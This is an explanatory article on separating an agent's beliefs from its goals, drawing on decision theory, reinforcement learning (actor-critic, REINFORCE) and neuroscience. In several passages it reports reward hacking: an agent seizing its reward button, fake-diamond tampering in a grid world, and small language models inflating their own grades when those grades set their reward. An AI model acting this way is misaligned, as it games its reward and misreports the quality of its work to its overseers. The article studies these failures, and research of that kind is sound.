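# Epistemic and instrumental layers in agents: can a reasoning system protect its beliefs from its goals?

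## What does it mean to separate an agent's beliefs from its goals?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a chess program. Many designs for artificial agents, and many theories of natural ones, divide the agent into two parts. One part, the epistemic layer, forms beliefs about how things stand and what will happen next, and is corrected only when those beliefs are inaccurate. The other part, the instrumental layer, uses the beliefs to choose the actions that best serve the agent's goals. The two-level picture is the view that an agent has, or needs, an epistemic layer protected from its instrumental layer.

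A patient considering an operation wants an estimate of the risk that does not depend on how much the surgeon wants to operate. The patient can ask for a second opinion from a doctor who does not share that wish, but an agent that relies on its own estimates needs something in its design to keep its goals from influencing them.

### Probability and utility

Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of how to choose under uncertainty, treats beliefs and goals as separate quantities from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists three components: a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it; a probability function, which gives each event a number between 0 and 1; and a rule for combining them. Theorists often read the probabilities as degrees of belief, or credences. Someone who is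 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8, in the convention that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* follows. The rule for combining the numbers is a weighted average:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

EU(A) is the expected utility of an act A. The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | A) is the probability of o supposing the agent chooses A, and U(o) is the utility of o. On this theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

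The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker can end up wet, dry but carrying an umbrella, or dry with free hands. The first two rows below use the encyclopedia's numbers, and the third changes the chance of rain.

| | Chance of rain | Utility: wet / carrying / free | Take umbrella | Leave umbrella |
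|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0 / 5 / 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Different goals | 0.6 | 2 / 4 / 8 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Different belief | 0.4 | 0 / 5 / 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the first row, the walker should take the umbrella. In the second, the chance of rain and the ranking of the outcomes are unchanged, but carrying an umbrella is now nearly as bad as getting wet, so the walker should leave it behind. In the third, the goals are the same as in the first row, but rain is less likely, so the walker should again leave the umbrella behind. Probabilities and utilities can each change without the other changing, and nothing in the formula lets the size of a utility alter a probability.

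Bayesian updating is the standard rule for how a probability should change when evidence arrives. The agent starts with a credence in each possibility and, on learning something, shifts weight towards the possibilities that made that evidence more likely. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the simplest case, in which an agent starts with a large collection of possible environments and rules out those that contradict its observations. Suppose that dark clouds gather before 80% of rainy walks and 40% of dry ones. A walker who gave rain a probability of 0.6 and then sees dark clouds should raise it to (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75, regardless of how they feel about carrying an umbrella.

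### The vocabulary of learning agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from the results of its own actions. At each step the agent receives a number called the reward, which defines its goal, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the search for the policy with the greatest expected total reward as a case of maximising expected utility, with reward in place of utility.

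A world model is an agent's internal means of predicting what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Some agents, called model-free, have no world model and learn a policy by trial and error alone. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation, usually with later rewards counting for less. It is hard to classify as either a belief or a goal because it concerns reward, which the agent is after, but is also a prediction that experience can prove wrong.

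Most current systems learn from gradients. The training procedure repeatedly works out which small change to each of a network's many adjustable numbers would improve a score, then makes those changes. The score measures how close a prediction came to what happened if the system is a predictor, and depends on reward if it is a policy. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) uses "gradient" more broadly, for any direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. In that sense, a Bayesian update also provides a gradient.

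Murphy's general model of an agent shows where the two layers would lie. The agent keeps an internal state z, which stands for its beliefs about the world. After an action a it predicts its next state with a function P, and then corrects the prediction with a function U (here an update rule, not a utility) when an observation o arrives:

new z = U(P(z, a), o)

A separate learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters using the action, the belief state and the reward. The rule for updating beliefs does not use the reward. But these equations don't specify where P and U came from. If reward influenced them, the agent's goals would affect its beliefs indirectly, even though no individual belief update uses reward.

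### Directions of fit

Philosophers draw the same contrast without mathematics. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys (quoted in Sobel and Copp, 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. As Thompson (1998) summarises in *Intention*, the detective corrects the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing the contents of the basket.

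Beliefs are like the detective's record and desires like the shopping list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the usual terms for this difference. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit because it is supposed to conform to the world, and a desire has a world-to-mind direction because the world is supposed to conform to it. A belief is therefore true or false, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied. A detective who writes down wine because his client hopes for wine is treating his record as a shopping list.

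Turning the image into a definition is harder. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the opposite content, whereas a desire tends to persist and to dispose the person to change the situation. Sobel and Copp give the counterexample of a driver on a hot, dry road who sees what look like puddles but never stops believing that the road is dry. The definition could exclude such cases by requiring that the driver take the appearance to be accurate, but taking it to be accurate is itself a belief, so the definition becomes circular. Some desires don't fit the definition either. A fan who supports a football team only while it wins has a desire that disappears when the team starts losing, much as a belief should disappear when the facts contradict it.

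Sobel and Copp accept that different norms govern belief and desire, but deny that direction of fit explains what the two states are. The norms are enough to state the two-level picture, which needs only the rule that evidence, not goals, should correct beliefs. They are much less helpful for identifying which parts of an unfamiliar system are its beliefs.

### The straw agent

*Embedded Agency* is about agents that, like all physical agents, belong to the world they act on and are made of parts. One worry is that these parts may work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a "straw agent", a deliberately crude design with two subsystems. The epistemic subsystem's only goal is to have accurate beliefs, and the instrumental subsystem uses those beliefs to track its own success.

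Beliefs need to track the world because an agent cannot compare its goal with the world directly. A robot whose job is to fill a warehouse compares its goal with what it believes about the warehouse, then chooses actions that should bring the two closer. Its measure of success will therefore rise if the shelves fill up, but also if its belief about the shelves changes while they stay empty. Demski and Garrabrant connect this with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it. They say that a system that optimises an expectation, without direct feedback on the thing that matters, may acquire perverse incentives. In the straw agent, an instrumental subsystem far more capable than the epistemic one might try to fool it. They add that too strong an epistemic subsystem could also lead to bad results.

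They also say that it is "not particularly realistic" to treat the two subsystems as separate agents with goals of their own. This caveat affects how to read the claim that one subsystem wants accuracy. Updating the walker's belief from 0.6 to 0.75 with Bayes' rule required no goal, and an epistemic layer can likewise be a procedure that has no aims and is corrected by its errors. A subsystem that did want accuracy might try to make the world easier to predict. Demski and Garrabrant still use the example because subsystems that work against each other are hard to avoid in less artificial designs, and harder still when nobody built the subsystems on purpose.

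### Corrupted beliefs and wireheading

An agent's beliefs are corrupted when its goals, rather than evidence, change them. The best-known form is wishful thinking, in which an agent judges an outcome more likely because it wants it. The third row of the umbrella table could be an example. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.6 chance of rain, but the walker, who dislikes umbrellas, lowers their estimate to 0.4 without learning anything new. Leaving the umbrella now seems to be worth 6, compared with 5 for taking it. Given the evidence, leaving it is worth only 4, so the walker makes the worse choice by the same preferences that distorted the belief. Goals can also influence beliefs without corrupting them. Someone who checks the forecast because a wet walk would be miserable is looking for evidence because of a goal, but still bases their belief on what they find.

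Wireheading is a related failure in which an agent raises the signal that measures its success without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the word to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. Demski and Garrabrant describe a very capable artificial agent that programmers reward by pressing a button. The agent finds that it gets more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want.

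An agent can seize the reward button without holding any false beliefs. Its plan works because it understands the button correctly. Wireheading is therefore different from corruption of beliefs, though the two can overlap. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the function that computes reward from tampering with the information that the function receives. In its example of the latter, an agent in a small grid world earns reward for diamonds that appear in a goal area. The agent can step on a certain tile to add fake diamonds to its own view, as if it had taped pictures to its camera lens.

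An agent rewarded for seeing diamonds might cover its camera with pictures of them, but its beliefs may still stay accurate. The agent needs a clear view to navigate, which gives it some reason to leave the camera uncovered. Even if it covers the camera, representing the real diamonds can help its model predict future observations, because the pictures could later be removed. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed using this by computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that this works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. It also demands more of the epistemic layer, whose contents now determine how much reward the agent gets.

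Africa and Ting produced a simple form of wireheading in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models performed a task and then graded their own answers. In one condition the grade set the reward, while in another, with the same prompts, the reward came only from the true score. When Llama's grades set its reward for summarising news articles, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. A version rewarded by external scores, with no self-grading, reached a quality of about 0.20. The gap between grade and quality on summaries peaked at about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and was still about 0.55 when it did not, so a good part of the overconfidence arose without the incentive. The experiment measured the grades the models reported, so it doesn't show whether their internal estimates of their own work also shifted,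 which corruption of beliefs would require.

### Useful, durable, well defined

People arguing about the two-level picture often conflate whether the separation is useful, whether an agent can maintain it, and whether it is well defined.

Usefulness concerns what the agent gains and what it gives up. Demski argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that learning to act seems to depend on a separately trained predictor, but he also finds this separation impractical, because goals should influence which facts are worth predicting and how much computation to spend on them.

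Even a useful separation may not last. Training may cause reward to influence the part of the agent that forms beliefs, or an agent that can rewrite itself may find no reason to keep a component that does not serve its goals. Demski puts "incorruptible" in quotation marks when he applies it to the epistemic system.

Both of those disputes assume that there is a fact about which parts of the agent are beliefs and which are goals. The umbrella table shows why someone might doubt this. An observer who sees the walker set out without an umbrella cannot tell whether the second row or the third applies, because a change of goals and a change of belief lead to the same act. Observing more choices narrows the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry sets out representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, exactly one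 probability function fits them, together with a utility function that is fixed except for its scale. But in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, the encyclopedia notes, probabilities and utilities can change together and still describe the same agent. On that version, even a complete record of the agent's preferences can fit more than one way of dividing its beliefs from its goals, and whoever describes the agent must choose between them.

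## Why might a learning agent need two layers?

When a strategy succeeds or fails, an agent has to work out which parts of it were responsible. This is credit assignment, which Demski defines in *The Credit Assignment Problem* as turning feedback into improvements to a strategy. The strategy can be a set of rules, the staff of a company or a neural network, as long as it has interacting parts and a signal, such as profit or reward, of how well the whole is doing. Demski argues that an agent cannot solve this problem for its actions unless it also learns to predict, and that the predictor then needs protection from the rest of the agent. He calls this part of his argument intuitive and conjectural.

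### Where the learning signal comes from

To improve, a learner needs a gradient in Demski's broad sense, which is a change that is more likely than not to help. Predictive learning gets one from every observation, or "for free" in Demski's phrase. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and it rains. A common way to score the forecast is to square its distance from the truth, with lower scores being better. The forecast of 0.6 scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while 0.9 would have scored 0.01 and 0.3 would have scored 0.49. The forecaster can therefore use a single rainy day to score every forecast it could have made, and can see that a higher probability would have scored better.

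Actions don't come with this information. If an agent turns left and receives a reward of 3, it doesn't learn what turning right would have brought, so it can't tell whether to turn left more or less often. The reward may not even be the result of turning left. Demski imagines an agent taking the critical action at time 12 and seeing the payoff at time 32, with many other actions in between.

Both difficulties shrink if the agent can start again. It can follow one complete strategy, add up the reward, return to the same starting point, try another, and keep whichever earned more. Demski calls this offline learning, and simulators and computer games allow it. He is concerned with online learning, in which the agent goes through a single stream of events and can't replay any of it.

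Demski calls the missing signal the gradient gap, and argues that an online agent has to use a signal from a task that already has one. The agent learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation, which it can do because prediction comes with gradients. It then judges each action by whether the predicted reward rose or fell afterwards. The predictions are now the policy's only information about which actions are good. If the policy could alter them, nothing would tie its learning signal to the reward the agent actually gets. This is why he thinks the epistemic system has to be "incorruptible".

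### Parasites in an economy of rules

Demski's example of what can go wrong comes from John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms. These algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions by selection and recombination. Holland's classifier systems applied the same idea to thinking. Each held a population of if-then rules that reacted to the environment and to messages from other rules. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) dates the proposal to 1976 and the first working program, CS-1, to 1978. CS-1 predicted the reward that would follow the use of each rule, and sharply reduced any prediction that turned out too high.

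In 1980 Holland replaced these predictions with payments between rules. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) explains how they work. Each rule has a strength, and every rule whose conditions are met bids a fraction of its strength for the right to act. The winners pay their bids to the rules whose messages triggered them. When the environment pays a reward, the rules active at that moment share it. Their strength rises, so they bid more the next time, and the rules that triggered them earn more. A reward takes about n repetitions to strengthen a rule that acted n steps before it, but no rule needs a record of what happened long ago.

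Holland describes a parasitic rule that could collect these payments by sending the message a useful rule needs, while doing nothing to bring about the situation in which the useful rule can act. Usually the useful rule then stays inactive, so the parasite pays its bid, receives nothing, and eventually becomes too weak to compete. Holland mentions but does not pursue a "more interesting case", in which the parasite is active at the same time as a rule that does prepare the situation.

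That case is the damaging one. Suppose every rule bids an eighth of its strength, and a useful rule divides 10 equally among the rules that trigger it. If a single contributor triggers it, the contributor's strength settles at 80, where its bid of 10 equals what it receives. If a parasite always sends a matching message at the same time, each receives 5 and both settle at a strength of 40. The contributor now bids half as much, so it is more likely to lose its place to a worse rule.

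According to Demski, this problem was hard to solve. Rules could in principle determine which other rules should get credit, but that is a complex judgement for a tiny fragment of a thought process. Some researchers stopped assigning credit to individual rules and instead evolved whole sets of rules, judging each set by its overall performance. This "Pittsburgh" approach abandoned Holland's aim of learning during a continuing task.

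Demski doesn't discuss the later history, but it fits his argument well. Bull judges that Holland's move away from accurate prediction of reward was perhaps the most significant change between CS-1 and its successor. Stewart Wilson reversed that change in 1995 with XCS, in which a rule's chance of reproducing depends on how accurately it predicts reward, not on how much reward it receives. A rule that correctly predicts a poor result can therefore survive, although XCS still chooses actions by their predicted reward. Most modern classifier systems descend from this design. Baum, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, reached a similar point but kept the market, with prices that come to estimate the future reward from using each agent in the economy.

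However, systems without a separate accuracy score can sometimes perform well. Bull reports that ZCS, which Wilson published a year before XCS and which still rated rules by reward, later solved several standard test problems optimally and beat XCS on some noisy ones. But ZCS was particularly sensitive to some of its settings.

### One update of an actor and a critic

Reinforcement learning has a standard design with the structure that Demski describes, called actor-critic. The actor is the policy. The critic is a value function, written V, which predicts future reward. Suppose the agent takes an action in situation s, receives a reward r, and ends up in situation s′. The critic's error is:

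error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms together estimate the action's total reward once its result is known, and V(s) is what the critic expected beforehand. A positive error makes the action more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Wilson's ZCS updated its rules' strengths with an expression of the same form.

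Let V(s) be 4, the reward 1 and the discount 0.9. The table shows the error for three values of the next situation.

| V(s′) | Error | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|
| 5, an accurate estimate | 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5 | More likely |
| 3, an accurate estimate | 1 + 2.7 − 4 = −0.3 | Slightly less likely |
| 50, a number set by the actor | 1 + 45 − 4 = 42 | Much more likely |

In the third row, the actor has overwritten the critic's estimate. The action may be the same useless one as in the second row, which an accurate critic would have discouraged, but it now gets 28 times as much reinforcement as the good action in the first row.

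The critic also uses the same error to correct V(s). If it moves a tenth of the way each time, V(s) rises from 4 to 8.2, and any action that leads to s will then look better than it should. The critic would normally recover, because the rewards that follow s′ would fall far short of 50 and pull the estimate down, but it can't if the actor keeps resetting the estimate. Protecting the critic means letting only prediction errors change it, which the basic actor-critic design does by updating the actor and critic separately.

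Researchers usually call actor-critic methods model-free because no part of them predicts what the agent will observe. Demski objects that the critic still learns by predicting, though it predicts only reward.

### What Demski dislikes about the scheme

Demski dislikes his own conclusion, partly because it requires an agent to run two kinds of learning, one for the predictor and another for the policy. He thinks it would be more natural for feedback to train actions directly.

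This comes from a problem in the theory of ideal agents. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that fit its experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Only its beliefs change as it learns, while its decision rule stays fixed. Demski points out that this leaves little to say in favour of AIXI's policy except that it is the best one according to AIXI's own beliefs, which is true by construction.

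Classical decision theory gives a more satisfying explanation of why an agent should have beliefs. The complete class theorem starts with an agent that has no probabilities but will accept any change that makes it better off in some circumstances and worse off in none. The theorem derives probabilities for the agent to act on from this willingness alone, so the need for beliefs follows from the pursuit of goals. In machine learning, as Demski describes it, an agent instead needs beliefs before it can pursue its goals effectively, and there seems to be no way to justify those beliefs without relying on them.

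His other complaint is the practical one, that goals should guide what an agent predicts. In the two-level picture, every channel from goals to beliefs is also a route for something like Holland's parasites. He also suspects that an agent divided this way would not tile, meaning it would not pass its design on to its successors.

### Learning to act from reward alone

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Demski with a counterexample called REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE has a policy but neither a world model nor a critic. The policy gives each action a probability, and after acting, the agent makes the actions it took more likely in proportion to the reward that followed:

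change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is a small step size and R is the reward that followed. The last term is the direction in which to change θ so that the chosen action a becomes more likely.

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 3 and action B always gives 1, and the policy has a single number θ. Raising θ makes A more likely. While the two actions are equally likely, the last term is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B under the usual formula. Ignoring the step size, θ rises by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 each time the agent takes A and falls by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 each time it takes B. The second change is a mistake because it makes the worse action more likely. But the average change is (1.5 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = +0.5, so over many trials the policy drifts towards A. The agent never stores an estimate of either action's reward, and it can't tell from a single reward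 what the other action would have given.

A predictor would make the same learning less noisy. If the agent knows its average reward is 2, it can subtract this baseline from each reward. A then counts as +1 and B as −1, and θ rises by 0.5 after either action. The average change is the same as before, but learning now never moves θ in the wrong direction. Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (first published in 2001), describe reducing this kind of noise as the main motivation for adding a critic to such methods. Shah similarly held that critics make learning more efficient but that REINFORCE works without them.

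Demski replied that REINFORCE has a hidden model. In its textbook form, the algorithm waits until the end of an episode, such as one game of chess, and then credits each action with all the reward that followed it in that episode. Dividing experience into episodes assumes that nothing done in one game affects the reward in the next. An agent whose life is one long episode would never learn, because the algorithm learns only when an episode ends.

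Shah then proposed a version without episodes, in which every reward reinforces all the actions taken so far, giving less weight to older ones. At first Demski saw this weighting as another built-in model, and a poor one, in which recent actions always deserve the most credit. He then changed his mind. An unavoidable punishment will make whatever the agent did just before it less likely, but undeserved rewards should cancel this out in the long run. The weighting could therefore represent how much the agent cares about distant rewards, rather than an assumption about causes. Demski conceded that, on that reading, REINFORCE does close the gradient gap and is a plausible counterexample to his claim, though he added that this might still depend on properties of the environment.

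Baxter and Bartlett had already analysed an algorithm of this kind, GPOMDP, although Shah doubted that anyone could prove much about his version. Each action leaves a trace that shrinks by a factor β at every step, and each reward adjusts the policy in proportion to the traces that remain. They prove that the resulting estimate settles on a direction that approaches the true gradient as β approaches 1. GPOMDP doesn't need episodes, a critic or knowledge of how the environment works.

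The proof requires the memory of the trace, roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, to be longer than the environment's mixing time, which is the time it takes for the effects of the starting point to wear off. But a longer memory makes the estimate noisier. The companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), gives the variance as proportional to 1/(1 − β)², so raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the memory from about 10 steps to about 100 and multiplies the variance by 100.

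Researchers usually guarantee a finite mixing time by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to the same situations whatever it has done before. Recent work on learning without episodes, including *Regret Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2023) and *Order-Optimal Regret with Novel Policy Gradient Approaches in Infinite-Horizon Average Reward MDPs* (2024), still relies on this assumption. Demski thinks the assumption makes these methods irrelevant outside the laboratory. Even if the real world is ergodic, he writes in his essay, its mixing times are so long that the universe would reach heat death before the estimates converged.

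REINFORCE therefore shows that an agent can learn to act without a predictor. Ergodicity is a property of the environment, not a second layer inside the agent. Demski's argument still holds as a claim about efficiency. An agent that has to learn from few trials, in situations that seldom recur, will do much better with a predictor. That is a good reason to build one, and to protect it once the policy depends on it.

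### Evolution

Demski himself offers evolution as another counterexample, since it has produced highly capable organisms without predicting anything. Reproductive success serves as each genome's score, and because a population contains many variants at once, it tries the alternatives that a single agent never gets to see. In Demski's terms, evolution gets its gradients for free, just as prediction does.

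He doubts that an artificial agent could use the same method. Anyone who simulates evolution has to decide which candidates reproduce, as an animal breeder does, and so needs a measure of success from somewhere else. Shah replied that reinforcement learning normally assumes a reward function, which could serve as the measure. Shah is right about offline learning, where a programmer can run every candidate and compare their total rewards. An online agent also has a reward function, but it can't run a population of different versions of itself through the same events.

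Evolution also works too slowly for an individual animal to learn from it, since it selects only through survival and reproduction. If Demski is right about learning within a lifetime, animals would need two layers to learn that way, even though they evolved through a process with only one. Demski warns against treating each lifetime as one episode of evolution's learning. Parents and grandparents can improve their descendants' reproductive success in ways that leave them with fewer children of their own, so counting an animal's offspring would miss part of its contribution.

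### Does acting well require a model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. Their proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose an observer wants to know how often a certain button opens a door. The observer gives the agent a choice between two goals: to press the button 100 times and see the door open at most 30 times, or to press it 100 times and see the door open more than 30 times. A competent agent will pursue the goal it is more likely to achieve, and its first action shows which one it has picked. By varying the threshold until the choice flips, the observer can estimate the probability that the button works. The error in the estimate is at most

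√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability, n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error.

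The theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the next step, because Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can act perfectly even if its policy contains no information about the environment's probabilities. Their main proof also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

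These results describe what a capable policy contains, not how the agent acquired it. If REINFORCE alone produced such a policy, the policy would contain a model of the world that no accuracy score had trained. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem proves that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent may therefore need accurate information about the world without needing the separate part that the two-level picture requires to hold it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the meaning of "model" as still surprisingly ambiguous, and allows that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly.

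Demski also asked whether there could be an "AIXI of model-free learning", as intelligent as AIXI but without an explicit model. One existing candidate tries out every computable policy for longer and longer periods, which he considered "incredibly dumb" by comparison and which again relies on ergodicity. He preferred a method by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the agent decides when to evaluate its own changes and undoes them if they earned less on average than it has earned over its lifetime. This method needs neither episodes nor ergodicity, but Demski points out that the agent could learn nothing in a world where rewards steadily fall, a problem AIXI would not have. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes a newer candidate called AIQI, which weighs possible predictors of its own future reward instead of possible environments, as AIXI does. At each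 step it predicts the reward that would follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small fraction of random choices that let it explore.

Kim and Lee prove, without assuming ergodicity, that AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable from the situation it has reached. The proof therefore doesn't rule out earlier irreversible mistakes. It also assumes that one of the predictors under consideration is correct, a "grain of truth" assumption that Demski had hoped to avoid.

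AIQI shows that an agent can approach optimal behaviour without a world model, but it still uses a predictor. The predictor learns from the rewards that follow the agent's actions, as a critic does, which fits Demski's account of how agents learn to act. Kim and Lee leave open whether a similar agent could search through policies directly, which would be closer to the single layer Demski wanted.

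They also identify a drawback of predicting only reward. If AIQI learns from the experience of an agent with a different policy, it learns how much reward each action brought under that policy, and it can keep choosing badly in cases where AIXI would find the best actions. AIXI can find them because its knowledge of how the environment responds remains valid when the policy changes.

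## What happens when reward also trains perception and judgement?

An actor-critic agent keeps its critic accurate by letting only prediction errors change it. Training every part of the agent on reward is the most direct way to lose that protection. Training then changes a belief whenever the change would have brought more reward, whether or not the belief becomes more accurate.

### Ned and the spider

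The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) illustrates the problem in *Reward Is Not Enough* by imagining a human brain redesigned so that a single rule trains all of it. When something very bad happens, the rule works backwards through everything in the brain that led to the event and adjusts the connections so that similar situations are less likely to end the same way. Many artificial neural networks learn like this, through a method called backpropagation.

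A man called Ned receives the new brain and goes camping in the outback. He wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule makes camping in the outback less appealing to him, as its designer intended. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Any of these changes would have spared him the fright, and the rule does not distinguish between them on any other basis.

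Staying at home is a sensible change of policy for Ned. Keeping his eyes shut deprives him of evidence, but the beliefs he has may still be accurate. Only the change to his visual system corrupts his beliefs in the strict sense, because he can now look straight at a spider and not recognise it. Byrnes takes this as the reason for Demski's rule that reward must not train the epistemic system.

### The price of a missed spider

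The same rule that made Ned blind to spiders could restore his ability to see them, because a spider he fails to recognise can bite him, and a bite is worse than a fright. Whether it does depends on how much worse a bite is and how often missed spiders bite. Suppose that recognising a spider always lets Ned escape but gives him a fright, with a penalty of 1, while a bite has a penalty of 10. If 5% of missed spiders bite, missing one has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. That is less than the penalty for a fright, so reward training favours not seeing spiders. If 20% bite, the expected penalty is 2, and training favours seeing them.

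Reward favours whichever belief earns the most reward, even though Ned's training counts every fright and every bite in full here. That belief is the true one only when the penalties happen to favour the truth. The penalties can also push him towards seeing spiders that aren't there. Suppose a black shape may be a spider or a shadow, and that taking it for a spider carries a fright penalty of 1 in both cases.

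| Chance that a missed spider bites | Expected cost of missing one | Reward favours seeing a spider when the chance that the shape is one is |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | Never high enough |
| 20% | 2 | Above 50% |
| 50% | 5 | Above 20% |

In the last row, Ned learns to see spiders in shapes that are probably shadows. A detector trained on accuracy would behave the same way in all three rows, because how often spiders bite doesn't affect whether a shape is a spider.

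An agent with a separate epistemic layer also takes the danger into account, but only when it chooses what to do. Suppose a shape has a 30% chance of being a spider and half of all missed spiders bite, so that staying in the tent with a spider has an expected loss of 5. The expected loss from staying is then 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and the agent should accept a loss of up to 1.5 to get out, while still believing that the shape is probably a shadow. Ned is sure it is a spider. If he uses that belief to value escape, he gets 5, more than three times the correct value, because he counts the danger twice, first in forming his belief and again in valuing escape.

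Reward is more likely to favour not seeing spiders when the harm from a bite is delayed. Suppose a bite does its harm 20 steps later, and training discounts later penalties by a factor of 0.9 per step. The penalty of 10 then counts as only 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2, so reward favours not seeing spiders unless more than 82% of them bite. Poor credit assignment has a similar effect. Ned can't learn from a fatal bite, and if he usually wakes with a swollen leg and no idea why, training might trace only a quarter of the bites to the spiders he missed. With a 20% chance of a bite, the expected penalty that reaches his visual system then falls from 2 to 0.5.

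### Which parts of the brain does reward train?

Byrnes argues that real brains avoid Ned's problem because their main reward signal, which involves dopamine, trains only some of their systems. He says early sensory processing learns by predicting its own inputs, with no direct role for reward. Some later stages of vision seem to have a separate reward for finding and attending to important things, whether good or bad, so spotting a spider counts as a success. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the main reward, seem to learn little or nothing. If reward trained them, they could raise it just by changing the calculation. Other regions that help with the calculation, such as the amygdala, seem to have their own training signals.

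One reward signal may not be enough even for training behaviour. A songbird learning its song needs a reward that rises as its singing improves. But the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise, so choosing between practising and looking for food requires a reward that rises as its singing gets worse. Byrnes reports that songbirds evolved separate signals for the part of the brain that controls the song and the part that controls how the bird spends its time.

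A drawback of such a division is that the parts can conflict. Byrnes describes knowing that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe and still turning back, because his brainstem reacts to the drop regardless of what he knows. A brain whose parts were all trained on one signal might not have this conflict, but it would have Ned's problem.

The title of Byrnes's essay is a reply to *Reward Is Enough*, a paper by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind. Byrnes objects that the paper doesn't clearly separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. Reward is obviously enough to produce perception and language if evolution counts as reward learning, because evolution produced both. But he thinks the claim is mostly false if it is about what one animal learns from one reward signal.

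Byrnes's list is his own reading of neuroscience, and he qualifies most of it with "seems". Some experiments suggest that perception is less separate from goals than the list implies. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Balcetis and Dunning in which people shown a figure that could be a B or a 13 tended to see whichever would earn them the drink or food they preferred. It also cites a 2019 study by Leong and colleagues, which found that money prizes affected what people saw and used brain data to locate the distortion. These results show that goals can influence perception on a given occasion, but not that reward has trained the visual system, since a person who wants to see a B may pay more attention to the parts of the figure that look like one.

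### Taxes and half-trained judgement

The blogger Scott Alexander uses the same distinction to explain motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions one wants to be true. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, he divides brain regions into behavioural ones, which reward improves, and epistemic ones, which it would make worse. Someone mauled on a trip to see lions should become less inclined to take such trips, but no worse at recognising lions.

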